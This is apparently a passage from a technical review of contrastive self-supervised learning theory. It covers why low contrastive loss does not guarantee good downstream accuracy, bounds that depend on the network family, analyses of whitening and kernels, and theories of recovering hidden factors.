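Without hash pixels and with the full set of SimCLR augmentations, the three architectures had very similar accuracy at a given loss. To test whether architecture matters only for unusual data, Saunshi and colleagues trained a slightly modified ResNet to be bad at classification. At each step they subtracted the average representation of each class from the representations in that class and computed the contrastive loss on the result, so the network could not lower its loss by moving classes apart. It reached a small loss but had poor downstream accuracy, even though ordinary training succeeds with the same augmentations.

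This training shows that a useless encoder with a small loss exists for realistic augmentations too, and that an ordinary type of network can represent it. It is not evidence that ordinary training is at risk, because it uses the labels and nobody would do it in practice. Something about ordinary training must steer it away from such solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also found a loose relation between loss and accuracy when they varied the augmentations on CIFAR-10. The InfoNCE loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while linear accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. A bound that includes properties of the augmentations could in principle explain that spread, but not the differences between architectures in the hash-pixel experiment, where every architecture used the same augmentations.

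### The same failure in text

Saunshi and colleagues also ran a test on text, using AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. They compared a bag-of-words encoder, which averages one learned vector per word and ignores word order, with a GRU (a recurrent network) and a Transformer, which read the text in order and can represent much more complicated functions.

| Augmentation | Bag-of-words | GRU | Transformer |
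|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 30% of the words | Good | Good | Fails |
| Drop 30% and shuffle the rest | Good | – | Better, but still behind |
| Left or right half of the text | Good | Fails | Fails |
| Left half, right half or full text | Good | Good | Good |

The bag-of-words model reached an accuracy of about 90%, although its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than that of the other models. The Transformer reached a very low loss when the augmentation only dropped words, but a topic classifier trained on its representations performed poorly. Shuffling the words improved its performance, which suggests that it had been using word order to recognise individual articles.

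The overlap account does not easily explain the last row of the table. Adding the unaltered text as a possible view makes two articles less likely to share a view, yet with it both the GRU and the Transformer succeeded. Saunshi and colleagues tested one simple explanation, that the classifier reads full articles while the encoder had seen only halves. Averaging the representation over augmented views at test time instead gave almost identical results.

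They also trained encoders with two outputs so they could plot the representations on a circle. With word dropping, the Transformer was almost perfectly invariant, and each of the four topics had the same distribution around the circle. Ordinary training had found the shuffled encoder described in the lemma. The bag-of-words model was only roughly invariant, but its topics occupied different quadrants.

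### Shortcut solutions

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied which features an encoder picks when several would do, and proved a narrower version of the result before Saunshi and colleagues did. They describe each image by several independent features. An encoder suppresses a feature if the encoder's output distribution is the same whatever value the feature takes. They assume that no two images share a view, that every feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere, and that the number of negatives is unlimited. Under these assumptions, for any feature, one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes its values both minimise InfoNCE. For example, an encoder that outputs only the colour feature is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, and so is one that outputs only the shape feature.

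To see whether this happens in trained networks, they used SimCLR to train 33 ResNet-18 encoders under different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that each have one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better and the photographed objects worse. Lower loss can therefore mean lower accuracy, even across runs of one architecture, if the task depends on a feature that is harder to learn.

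The difficulty of the contrastive task determines which features the encoder learns. With a high temperature, the encoders represented colour well and the other features poorly. A low temperature, which gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the anchor, reversed this. Robinson and colleagues proved an idealised version of the trade-off, in which every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses a feature if all positives and negatives share the same value of it. Negatives that match the anchor in colour lead the network to learn shape at the expense of colour.

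Their remedy subtracts a small constant from the similarity of the positive pair and adds it to the similarities of the negatives, which weakens whatever features the encoder currently uses to tell the positive pair from the negatives. Training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures they tried. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. Either such shortcuts reduce accuracy only slightly under standard augmentations, or the remedy removes only a few of them.

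Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, found that suppression can occur without disjoint augmentations. They added channels to each image encoding a random integer that both views shared. A few bits of this integer were enough to suppress the features of the photograph, and could prevent the network from learning them at all. So few bits cannot identify one image among thousands, so an encoder that also used the photograph could reach a lower loss. Training still got stuck on the easy feature, which makes this a failure of optimisation rather than a tie between equally good minima. Colour is an everyday example. Two crops of a photograph have similar colours, and without random colour shifts SimCLR learns colour at the expense of the object's class.

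### A bound that holds for any encoder

Saunshi and colleagues concluded that the analysis has to include the network family. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023) replied directly in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*. They bound the probe's squared error for an encoder of any architecture and size, without any measure of the network family's complexity. Their bound uses the trace gap, which measures how far the encoder falls short of the top eigenfunctions, instead of the loss.

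This does not contradict the lemma. The theorem requires the trace gap to be below 1, and the trace gap is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue that the encoder leaves out. With disjoint augmentations and fewer outputs than images, that eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. From this point of view, disjoint augmentations are bad because they contain no information about which images belong together. But then the theorem cannot explain why ResNet-18 succeeds with hash pixels, or why a linear encoder succeeds on the hypercube.

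The bound can also require many labels when augmentations do overlap. The number required grows with what Zhai, Liu and colleagues call augmentation complexity, which is larger the more precisely a view identifies its source. For disjoint augmentations, its square equals the number of possible inputs. On the 50-entry hypercube, if the augmentation instead hides each entry with probability one half, the square is $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million, and the bound becomes informative only with billions of labelled examples. Zhai, Liu and colleagues consider this exponential growth the main limitation of their work. They suspect that it usually occurs with high-dimensional data when no inductive bias narrows down the possible functions, and they conjecture that augmentations avoid it on real data by capturing the data's low-dimensional structure.

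## Theories that include the network's architecture

When different images share no augmented views, every bound based only on the loss and the augmentations fails, because some encoder reaches the lowest loss while scrambling the classes. This counterexample doesn't apply if the network cannot compute that encoder, so Saunshi and colleagues restricted the theory to a limited class of encoders. The invariance explanation then becomes more specific: many functions are equally invariant, training finds the ones that the network can express, and the probe succeeds if the label depends on those.

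### Encoders that are linear in fixed features

Saunshi and colleagues analyse encoders of the form $f(a)=W^\top\phi(a)$. Here $\phi(a)$ is a fixed list of features of the view $a$, and training adjusts only the weights $W$. One example is a network with every layer frozen except the last.

Every output of such an encoder is a weighted sum of the features, so the ranking by smoothness has to start again within this family. For a weighted sum $g$, consider the ratio

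$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_+[g(a)\,g(a')]}{\mathbb{E}[g(a)^2]} = 1 - \frac{D(g)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[g(a)^2]},$$

which is 1 if $g$ is invariant. Let $\lambda_1$ be the largest ratio that any weighted sum reaches, $\lambda_2$ the largest among weighted sums uncorrelated with that one, and so on. If the features can express every function of a view, these numbers are the eigenvalues of the augmentation graph. With fewer features, each of them stays the same or falls, because there are fewer functions to choose from.

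For an encoder with $d$ outputs and spectral loss $L$, the error rate of the best probe is at most

$$\frac{4\big(2\Delta+\sqrt{R}\big)}{1-\lambda_{d+1}} + \frac{2d\,(L-L^*)}{\lambda_d\,(\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1})^2}.$$

The bound holds for any rule that guesses the label, coded as ±1, from a single view. $\Delta$ is the fraction of views on which the guess is wrong, and $R$ is the mean squared error of the weighted sum of features that best imitates the guess. $L^*$ is the lowest loss within the family, not among all encoders. Removing features tightens the bound by lowering $\lambda_{d+1}$, but it can also loosen the bound by raising $R$, because the remaining features may express the label less well.

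In the hypercube example, if the features are the 50 entries themselves and the label is the first entry, then $\Delta$ and $R$ are both zero. The ten untouched entries have eigenvalue 1 and the 40 rescaled ones have 0.75. For an encoder with ten outputs, the bound is $320\,(L-L^*)$, so an encoder that reaches the minimum within the family classifies perfectly. Without the restriction to this family, more than $10^{15}$ independent functions are invariant, one for each possible input, and the bound is vacuous.

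The guarantee is narrower than the experiment it is meant to explain, in which the label was the sign of a weighted sum of ten entries and the linear encoder reached 99.5% accuracy. If the label is a majority vote of nine entries, the best weighted sum approximates it with $R \approx 0.33$. The left-hand term alone is then about 9, so the guarantee is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

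The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes fixed features, whereas contrastive learning is meant to learn good ones.

### Clusters that the network can tell apart

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extended the idea to networks that learn their features. For a set $S$ of views and a function $g$ that the network can compute, they define

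$$Q_S(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+\big[(g(a)-g(a'))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(a)-g(b))^2\big]},$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are a positive pair inside $S$, and $a$ and $b$ are unrelated views from $S$. This is the positive-pair discrepancy measured against its natural yardstick, but within one part of the data. If $S$ consists of two groups with no positive pairs between them, a function that is constant on each group and differs between them has $Q_S(g)=0$. A large value means that $g$ cannot separate $S$ into parts without also separating many positive pairs.

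A division of the views into $m$ sets forms *minimal implementable clusters* if it meets two conditions. First, some network in the family outputs exactly 1 for a view's own cluster and 0 for the others. Second, no function the network can compute splits a cluster cleanly, meaning that $Q_S(g)\ge\beta$ for every cluster $S$ and every weighted sum $g$ of the network's outputs. A cluster may still contain thousands of disconnected pieces, such as one for each photograph, as long as the network cannot separate them.

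Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of positive pairs that cross between clusters, and let $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ be the shares of views in the smallest and largest cluster. Suppose the label is constant on each cluster, the encoder has exactly $m$ outputs, and it minimises a version of the spectral loss within the network family. The mean squared error of the best probe is then at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha}.$$

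With ten equal clusters, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.5$, the bound is about 0.022. Each misclassified point has a squared error of at least one half, so the error rate is at most 4.4%. The bound holds only if $\alpha$ is smaller than $P_{\min}$. For 1,000 equal clusters, fewer than one positive pair in 1,000 may link different clusters.

A small version of the hypercube shows how a network family favours one division over another. Each input has two entries, each either +1 or −1. The augmentation keeps the left entry and multiplies the right one by a random number between ½ and 1. On a plane, the views form four short vertical segments, and no positive pair contains views from two different segments. The table gives two ways to divide the segments into two groups, with the output that a function would need on each segment.

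| Segment | Split by left entry | Split by right entry |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 1 |
| Upper right | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0 |

Both splits are perfectly invariant. A linear function can split by left entry if it adds 1 to that entry and halves the result. It cannot split by right entry, because to be constant along the upper-left segment it must ignore the right entry, and it then gives the same output on the segment below.

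HaoChen and Ma also proved a version in terms of eigenfunctions, which needs fewer outputs when the clusters are arranged regularly. With ten invariant entries, a linear model can distinguish $2^{10}$ clusters, but ten outputs are enough to describe them. They worked out several such cases exactly, and the table applies their results to inputs with 50 entries. The right-hand column gives the number of outputs up to which a more flexible family can reach the minimum loss and still fail on the downstream task.

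| Network family | Labels it can handle | Outputs that suffice | More flexible family can fail up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One of ten invariant entries | 10 | $2^{49}$ outputs (any function) |
| One-layer ReLU | Any function of ten invariant entries | 1,024 | $2^{40}$ outputs (any function) |
| Convolutional | Any function of a three-entry patch at a varying position | 8 | 199 outputs (one-layer ReLU) |

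ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is the standard nonlinearity in neural networks. The rows show that a one-layer ReLU network works for many more labels than a linear one, but it needs about a hundred times as many outputs, and therefore more labelled examples for the probe. The convolutional network does better than the plain one because it applies the same filters at every position, which suits a patch whose position varies.

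The hash-pixel experiment is consistent with this theory if the codes split the data into pieces that a ViT can separate and a ResNet cannot. HaoChen and Ma did not test that case, and they did not measure $\beta$ directly for any network. On CIFAR-10 they instead measured the smallest average positive-pair discrepancy that a network reached with $m$ uncorrelated outputs, each with a mean square of 1. An output whose values on the two views were unrelated would contribute 2. They trained pretrained networks for another 200 epochs with nine strengths of the term that keeps the outputs uncorrelated, and reported the best result on test images.

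| Outputs $m$ | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

They take the rise from top to bottom as evidence that the networks can divide the images into about ten groups but not into 300. The rise alone is weak evidence, because an average over functions ordered from smooth to rough goes up for any family, restricted or not. The size of the numbers is stronger evidence. If a view reveals its source image 99.5% of the time, as Saunshi and colleagues found for their augmentations, unrestricted functions could keep the average below about 0.02 even for 300 outputs, and the trained networks' averages are far higher. The measurements cannot show whether the networks are unable to compute smoother functions or training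 failed to find them.

The theorem also requires the number of outputs to equal the number of clusters. With more outputs, a restricted network may learn useless features instead of useful ones, which HaoChen and Ma list as an open problem. In practice, people choose the size of a projection head without knowing how many implementable clusters a ResNet has. The theorem does not cover InfoNCE either.

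### What a simple network learns from natural images

The results so far take the smooth functions as given. Torralba and Weiss calculated these functions for a particular network and the statistics of photographs. Part of their motivation was a 2021 finding by Baradad and colleagues that networks trained contrastively on images of noise, which contain no objects, learn features that work surprisingly well on real photographs.

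Their calculation starts with a simpler form of the loss. With many negatives, the uniformity part of InfoNCE is an average of logarithms of sums of terms $e^{-t\lVert y-y'\rVert^2}$, where $y$ and $y'$ are the representations of two images. Each sum places a small Gaussian bump of variance $\varepsilon = 1/(2t)$ on every representation and so estimates how crowded the space is around $y$. If the representations have a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the bumps add up to a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma+\varepsilon I$, and the average logarithm has an exact formula. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

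$$t\,\mathbb{E}\lVert y(x)-y(Tx)\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma+\varepsilon I) - \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)^{-1}\big),$$

where $Tx$ is an altered copy of the image $x$. For representations of length 1, $\varepsilon$ equals the temperature $\tau$. Torralba and Weiss require only that the average squared distance from the mean is 1. Under this constraint the uniformity part is lowest when the representation is white, which means that its outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

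The formula is exact only for Gaussian representations, but a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian form had nearly the same accuracy throughout training as one trained with InfoNCE.

The rest of the argument relies on two properties of photographs. First, their statistics are stationary, which means they do not depend on position. Neighbouring pixels, for example, are about as strongly correlated on the left of an image as on the right. Second, their power falls with frequency. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, and a wave's power is the squared size of its coefficient. Coarse waves, such as a gradual change from bright sky to dark ground, have most of the power.

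For large stationary images, the Fourier coefficients are approximately Gaussian and independent for almost all frequencies. The power at frequency $k$ then has a standard deviation equal to its mean, $g(k)$. Torralba and Weiss found that this holds approximately across the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and for fractal noise, which consists of random waves whose power falls with frequency. Dividing each power by $g(k)$ therefore gives a white representation, meaning nearly uncorrelated numbers with equal variance.

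#### Easy augmentations leave a tie

Three augmentations leave the rescaled powers unchanged. The first is a crop that wraps around the edges, so that it only shifts the image, which moves its waves without changing their size. The second is a random change of brightness and contrast. Brightness affects only the constant part of the image, which the representation leaves out, and contrast multiplies all powers by one factor, which disappears when the vector is rescaled to length 1. The third is a blur that deletes all waves above some frequency and keeps the rest intact.

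The representation is therefore perfectly aligned and white, and no encoder of any architecture can achieve a lower Gaussian loss. The same is true for any choice of frequencies below the cutoff. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has about 500 distinct frequencies, so without the blur there are more than $10^{50}$ ways to choose 32 of them. All of these representations are perfectly invariant and have the same loss, and a network with a single convolutional layer can compute any of them.

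This tie is a serious problem for the idea that invariance selects useful features. A solution made of 32 of the finest waves ties with one made of 32 of the coarsest, and Torralba and Weiss see no reason to expect an arbitrary choice among such solutions to help with recognition. Restricting the network does not help either, because the simple network here can express all the tied solutions. Torralba and Weiss break the tie by making the augmentations harder.

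#### Noise breaks the tie

A simple network cannot remove noise added to the shifted image, so it cannot be perfectly invariant. Real crops have a similar effect, since shifting the crop window replaces a strip along the edge with new content. Torralba and Weiss also allow any blur. They consider a network that applies one convolutional layer, squares the filter outputs, averages them over all positions and applies a linear projection.

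Squaring and averaging a filtered image gives its total energy, which is the sum over all frequencies of the image's power times the filter's power. Each output of the network is therefore a weighted sum of the image's powers, so contrastive learning in this network is learning with those powers as fixed features.

For each frequency, let $r_k$ be the average squared change in power between an image and its altered copy, divided by the variance of the power. This is again the discrepancy relative to variance, and it equals 2 for two unrelated images. Noise makes $r_k$ small where the image has a lot of power and large where it has little. For a blur that shrinks wave $k$ by a factor $h_k$, the ratio is $(1-h_k^2)^2$. A contrast change by a factor $a$ gives $(1-a^2)^2$ at every frequency, so it does not favour any of them.

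Because powers at different frequencies are uncorrelated and each augmentation acts on them separately, mixing frequencies brings no advantage. The best filters are pure waves, or sinusoids, and the only remaining question is how much of the output's variance to give to each one. If frequency $k$ gets the variance $P_k$, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_k \Big[r_kP_k-\varepsilon\log(P_k+\varepsilon)-\frac{\varepsilon P_k}{P_k+\varepsilon}\Big],\qquad \sum_k P_k=1,$$

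with no $P_k$ below zero. Waterfilling, a method that engineers use to divide power among communication channels, finds the minimum. All $P_k$ start at zero. The algorithm repeatedly gives a small amount of variance to the frequency with the lowest value of

$$r_k-u_k-u_k^2,\qquad u_k=\frac{\varepsilon}{P_k+\varepsilon},$$

until it has used up the total of 1. This expression is the change in the loss per unit of added variance. It starts at $r_k-2$ and rises as a frequency receives more, so the next portion may go elsewhere.

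Take $\varepsilon=0.5$ and three frequencies with $r_k$ of 0.05, 0.60 and 1.60. At the start, all the variance goes to the steadiest frequency, with $r_k=0.05$. When its expression has risen to −1.4, the frequency with $r_k=0.60$ begins to receive variance as well. At the end, these two have about 0.75 and 0.25 of the variance. The noisiest frequency, with $r_k=1.60$, has none, because its expression never drops below its starting value of −0.4 and the other two have only risen to −0.51.

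The result is *partial whitening*. The network discards frequencies that change too much between views and divides the power of each remaining frequency by its expected size, so that rare fine detail counts about as much as common coarse structure. The network's sensitivity therefore rises with frequency until the frequencies become too noisy to be useful. The most sensitive frequencies form a ring around zero frequency for fractal images and a diamond for CIFAR-10.

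#### The trained networks

Torralba and Weiss trained such networks, with 256 filters of 11 × 11 pixels and 32 outputs, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six sets of synthetic images. The two views were shifted crops, each 84% of the original size. The filters became sinusoids in every case, with both squaring and ReLU, and the sensitivity to each frequency roughly followed the prediction. InfoNCE also produced sinusoids on CIFAR-10. On colour images, each sinusoid responded to only one of three uncorrelated channels, which for photographs are roughly grey, red–green and blue–yellow.

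The network learned sinusoids even when the two views were identical. Every function is perfectly invariant in that case, so the filters can only have come from the uniformity part of the loss, the architecture and the images. Invariance also played a modest role in a recognition test. A nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10 was considerably more accurate with trained filters than with random ones. But for most augmentations, the trained ReLU network did only about as well as a method that has little invariance and does not train on positive pairs. This method projects images onto their 32 main directions of variation and partially whitens the result. Its accuracy is 45%, or 47% with mirrored copies of the training images.

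The theory also explains how networks can learn useful features from images of noise, because images affect its solution only through their expected power spectrum. Fractal noise with a spectrum like that of photographs therefore leads to the same frequencies and weights, although it contains no objects. In support of this, networks trained on synthetic images were more accurate on CIFAR-10 when the spectrum of their training images was closer to that of CIFAR-10.

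When Torralba and Weiss used a strong augmentation recipe that is standard in practice, with crops of random size and shape, mirroring and nonlinear colour changes, the filters became localised patterns instead of sinusoids, and accuracy exceeded that of partial whitening. The theory does not derive these filters. It covers networks with one hidden layer, which are far less accurate than modern networks, and its claim about images of noise is untested for the deep networks used in practice.

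### Kernel models and the meaning of an augmentation

A kernel model is linear in fixed features, and it can have infinitely many of them because it needs only their dot products. Very wide neural networks can behave approximately like kernel models during training, so theorists use kernel models as substitutes for real architectures. The kernel in the analysis by Zhai, Liu and colleagues instead comes from the augmentations, so their bound holds for any encoder but cannot distinguish one architecture from another.

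Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning*, used a kernel to represent the architecture and reversed the usual question. They asked which augmentation makes training on a given set of images produce a desired representation $f^*$ with $d$ outputs. For VICReg and the spectral loss, their augmentation leaves the image unchanged with probability one half. Otherwise it projects the image's feature vector onto the $d$ directions that $f^*$ uses, removing its components in all other directions.

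The target $f^*$ depends only on the surviving directions, so it is exactly invariant. A function that uses any of the deleted directions generally changes between views. Minimising the loss requires $d$ independent outputs that agree across views, and $f^*$ uses all $d$ surviving directions. Every minimiser with the smallest possible weights therefore equals $f^*$ up to an invertible linear transformation and a shift, which do not affect a linear probe. A more complicated alteration gives the same result for Barlow Twins.

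The construction can make any target representation the optimum, even a useless one, as long as its outputs are not redundant. The augmentations needed for a given target depend on the kernel. Feigin and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST digits and a target taken from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The augmented digits did not look like the originals, and different kernels required visibly different augmentations for the same target. In most tests, the representation learned with these augmentations was at a distance of 0.2 to 0.7 from the target after the best rotation, compared with 120 for a random representation.

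The effect of an augmentation on what training learns depends on the architecture. Deleting a feature direction is a precise operation in one architecture's feature space but may have no counterpart in another's. The construction requires the target in advance, so it does not explain how training could discover a good target. It also requires fixed features. In a real network of finite width, $f^*$ is still a global minimum, but there may be others, and the proof does not show which one training reaches.

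### Whether a network can represent the optimum

HaoChen and colleagues assumed that some network in the chosen family reaches the lowest spectral loss. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (Li and Neuman, 2025) derives a version of this from assumptions about the data. Li and Neuman suppose the images lie on a smooth, connected surface of dimension $m$ within the much larger space of pixel values, and that the augmentation adds a little Gaussian noise.

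As the number of views $n$ grows and the graph connects only increasingly close views, the graph's eigenvectors converge to smooth functions on the surface. These functions are the surface's low-frequency waves, comparable to sinusoids on a flat image. ReLU networks can approximate smooth functions efficiently, so they can approximate the eigenvectors. The required depth grows like $\log n$ and the width like $n^{m/(m+4)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the dimension of the surface, not the number of pixels.

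Convergence is slow unless $m$ is small. The error shrinks like $n^{-1/(m+4)}$, again up to a logarithmic factor, so on a 20-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about $2^{24}$ (17 million) times as many views.

The theorem also applies to a slightly different graph from the one that training uses. It requires augmentation noise much weaker than the distance scale that sets the graph's edge weights, whereas in contrastive training the augmentation determines both. In a simulation, Li and Neuman drew 4,000 points from a dumbbell-shaped surface, where the smoothest nontrivial eigenvectors should separate the two ends. The eigenvectors did so with the recommended settings but not when the two scales were equal. Crops and colour shifts are even further from the theorem's conditions, because they move an image a long way in pixel space. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists,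 but it doesn't show that training finds it.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, study the same question for InfoNCE. The ideal score for this loss is the temperature times the logarithm of the positive-pair kernel, plus any function of the anchor. A real network can only compute a dot product of two $D$-dimensional vectors. They decompose the logarithm of the kernel into pairs of functions, ordered by singular value, and show that the excess loss is at most a constant times the sum of the squared singular values beyond the $D$-th.

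In the cat-and-dog example, these squares are 1.20 for the class function, 0.26 for the constant and 0.003 for each of the two functions that involve colour, so two outputs leave a remainder of about 0.006. If the squares fall like $1/i^2$, about 100 outputs are enough for a remainder of 0.01, but if they fall like $1/i^{1.5}$, reaching that remainder takes tens of thousands.

This bound requires the logarithm of the kernel to be finite and continuous for all pairs of views. Any two views must therefore have some chance of being paired, but a crop of a dog is never paired with a crop of a lorry. A more general theorem requires only a finite minimum loss. It shows that sufficiently large networks can come as close to that minimum as desired, but it does not give their size. Under the assumption of only moderate smoothness, the number of outputs proven sufficient grows exponentially with the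 size of the input. For views with 3,072 pixel values and an error of 0.1, this number is of the order of $10^{1536}$, even at the highest smoothness that the theorem considers.

The encoders need only $K$ outputs if the data have $K$ hidden classes, one view always reveals the class, and the two views are independent given the class. One encoder then has to give only the probability of each class, and the other the logarithm of the factor by which its view raises or lowers that probability. These conditions are close to the assumption of Arora and colleagues, and two crops of one photograph violate both for the same reason. The theory also lets the two views have separate encoders, as in CLIP. SimCLR uses one encoder for both, which limits the possible scores further.

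Their result on the downstream task, ranking true partners above random candidates, improves on the square-root bound of Li, Wei and colleagues if near-ties between candidates are rare. With augmentations, however, almost all random candidates have a kernel value close to zero, so near-ties are usual and the improvement disappears.

### What gradient descent selects

All of these theorems describe minima. When several minima tie, or when training stops early, the outcome depends on the path that gradient descent takes. A few papers analyse that path for small networks. HaoChen and Ma cite Tian (2022) on linear networks and Wen and Li (2021) on two-layer ReLU networks. According to Saunshi and colleagues, Wen and Li follow how features emerge during training when the data obey a sparse coding model, in which each input is a combination of a few patterns from a fixed collection. Photographs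 do not come with such a collection, and the analysis does not cover networks as deep as a ResNet or a ViT.

Torralba and Weiss observed the effect directly in their one-layer networks. If the random starting weights of the final projection are large, gradient descent barely changes them and lowers the loss by adjusting the filters instead. They proved that if the network has as many filters as outputs and the projection is frozen at a random orthogonal matrix, only sinusoidal filters minimise the loss. If the projection can also change, other filters can compute the same representation.

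Training length affects which sinusoids the network learns. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with shifted crops, the filters moved to higher frequencies during training. The loss kept falling, but recognition accuracy peaked around epoch 100 and then declined. The augmentations, architecture and loss function stayed the same throughout, so the useful features at epoch 100 depended partly on when training stopped.

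## The alternative account: recovering the data's hidden factors

A few hidden factors, such as an object's shape, its position and the colour of the light, largely determine what an image looks like. The main rival to the invariance explanation holds that contrastive training recovers these factors from the images, so labels that depend on them in a simple way become easy to predict. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, call the two accounts the Invariance Explanation and the Recovery Explanation, and argue for recovery. They object that the invariance account does not specify which factors are a nuisance, and that a later task may need a factor the augmentations treat as one.

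The two accounts conflict on how to choose augmentations. If training keeps whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, the augmentations should not change the factors that determine the label. The recovery theorems, however, require views to differ in every factor, including those.

### When training recovers the factors

Let $w$ be the list of an image's hidden factors and $G$ the process that turns factors into an image. The encoder $f$ receives only the image, so the question is how $h(w) = f(G(w))$ relates to $w$. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, answered it under these assumptions:

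- The factors form a point on a unit sphere, and all points are equally likely.
- Different factors always give different images.
- The factors $w'$ of the positive partner have a probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, w\cdot w'}$. This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a bell curve. It spreads equally in all directions around $w$, and a larger $\kappa$ makes it narrower.
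- The encoder is differentiable and flexible enough, its outputs lie on a sphere of the same dimension, and the temperature $\tau$ equals $1/\kappa$.

With unlimited negatives, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE then satisfies $h(w) = Aw$, where $A$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A single output may mix hue and position, but a linear probe can undo $A$.

The proof can start from the earlier result that InfoNCE recovers the positive-pair kernel up to a factor for each anchor. Here the kernel is proportional to $e^{\kappa\, w\cdot w'}$, so taking logarithms gives

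$$h(w)\cdot h(w') = w\cdot w' + c(w),$$

and $c(w)$ must be zero, because both dot products are 1 when $w'=w$. The encoder therefore preserves all dot products. Now take perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$ in the space of factors. Their images $h(e_i)$ are also perpendicular, and the coordinate of $h(w)$ along $h(e_i)$ is $h(w)\cdot h(e_i) = w\cdot e_i$. These are the coordinates of $w$, so $h$ only turns or mirrors the sphere.

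A SimCLR-style head can express this von Mises–Fisher kernel exactly, and ordering functions by smoothness also agrees with the theorem. For three-dimensional $w$ and $\kappa = 3.3$, the three coordinates of $w$ have eigenvalue 0.70 and the next functions, which are quadratic, have 0.37, so the hidden factors are the functions that change least between views. The two accounts therefore agree in this idealised setting, although no factor is invariant.

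Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten factors and a random invertible network as $G$. A linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.4% of the factors' variance ($R^2$), compared with 67.0% for the raw observations and 99.7% for a network trained on the true factors. This share stayed above 98% when the factors were not uniform or the partners followed another distribution. It dropped sharply when the factors were more concentrated than the partners, because positive pairs then look like negatives. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning succeeds in practice because it approximately inverts the process that generated the data. But all ten factors varied in these simulations, and nobody knows the true factors of natural photographs.

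The result extends beyond InfoNCE to LeJEPA, a method without negatives that pushes the representation towards a Gaussian distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that LeJEPA recovers the factors linearly if and only if they are Gaussian, and that recovery degrades gradually when training meets its objectives only approximately. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) cites experiments by Klindt and colleagues in which InfoNCE, VICReg and LeJEPA's penalty all recovered Gaussian factors almost perfectly. Recovery is still guaranteed only up to a rotation. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each factor separately.

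### Factors that never change

Cropping and colour shifts do not turn a dog into a lorry, so real augmentations leave some factors alone. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, built this into the model. They split the factors into content $c$, which both views share, and style $s$, which may change. Style may depend on content, so dogs may appear on grass more often than lorries do. Their encoder has as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

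$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2 - H\big(f(x)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the outputs are more spread out, so this is an idealised form of alignment and uniformity.

By the theorem, the encoder's output is an invertible function of the content alone. An encoder can compute the content and stretch it until its outputs are uniform, which makes both terms as low as possible. Every minimiser must therefore be perfectly invariant and uniform. Because the output is invariant, it cannot depend on style, since every style factor sometimes changes between views. It is also uniform and has as many dimensions as the content, so it cannot map different contents to the same point. The proof assumes a smooth, invertible generator, continuous factors and a positive probability density at all combinations of factors.

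In this result, training recovers hidden factors, as the recovery account says, but only those that the augmentations leave unchanged, as the invariance account says. It recovers them as a block, without separating them from each other. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) describes the same limit for contrastive training on pairs from different sources, such as images and text.

Under the theorem, the learned representation can be any invertible function of the content, however nonlinear, so a linear probe is not guaranteed to work. Every function of the content has eigenvalue 1, so the loss is no lower for simple functions than for complicated ones. The counterexamples involved the same kind of tie, but here the tied functions are smooth.

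In a simulation with five content and five style factors, nonlinear regression recovered the content with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the style with 0.07. When style depended on content, the $R^2$ for style rose to 0.80, because knowing the content helps to predict the style. Linear regression also recovered the content in that case, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so training had found a nearly linear solution, which the theorem does not guarantee.

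### The diversity condition

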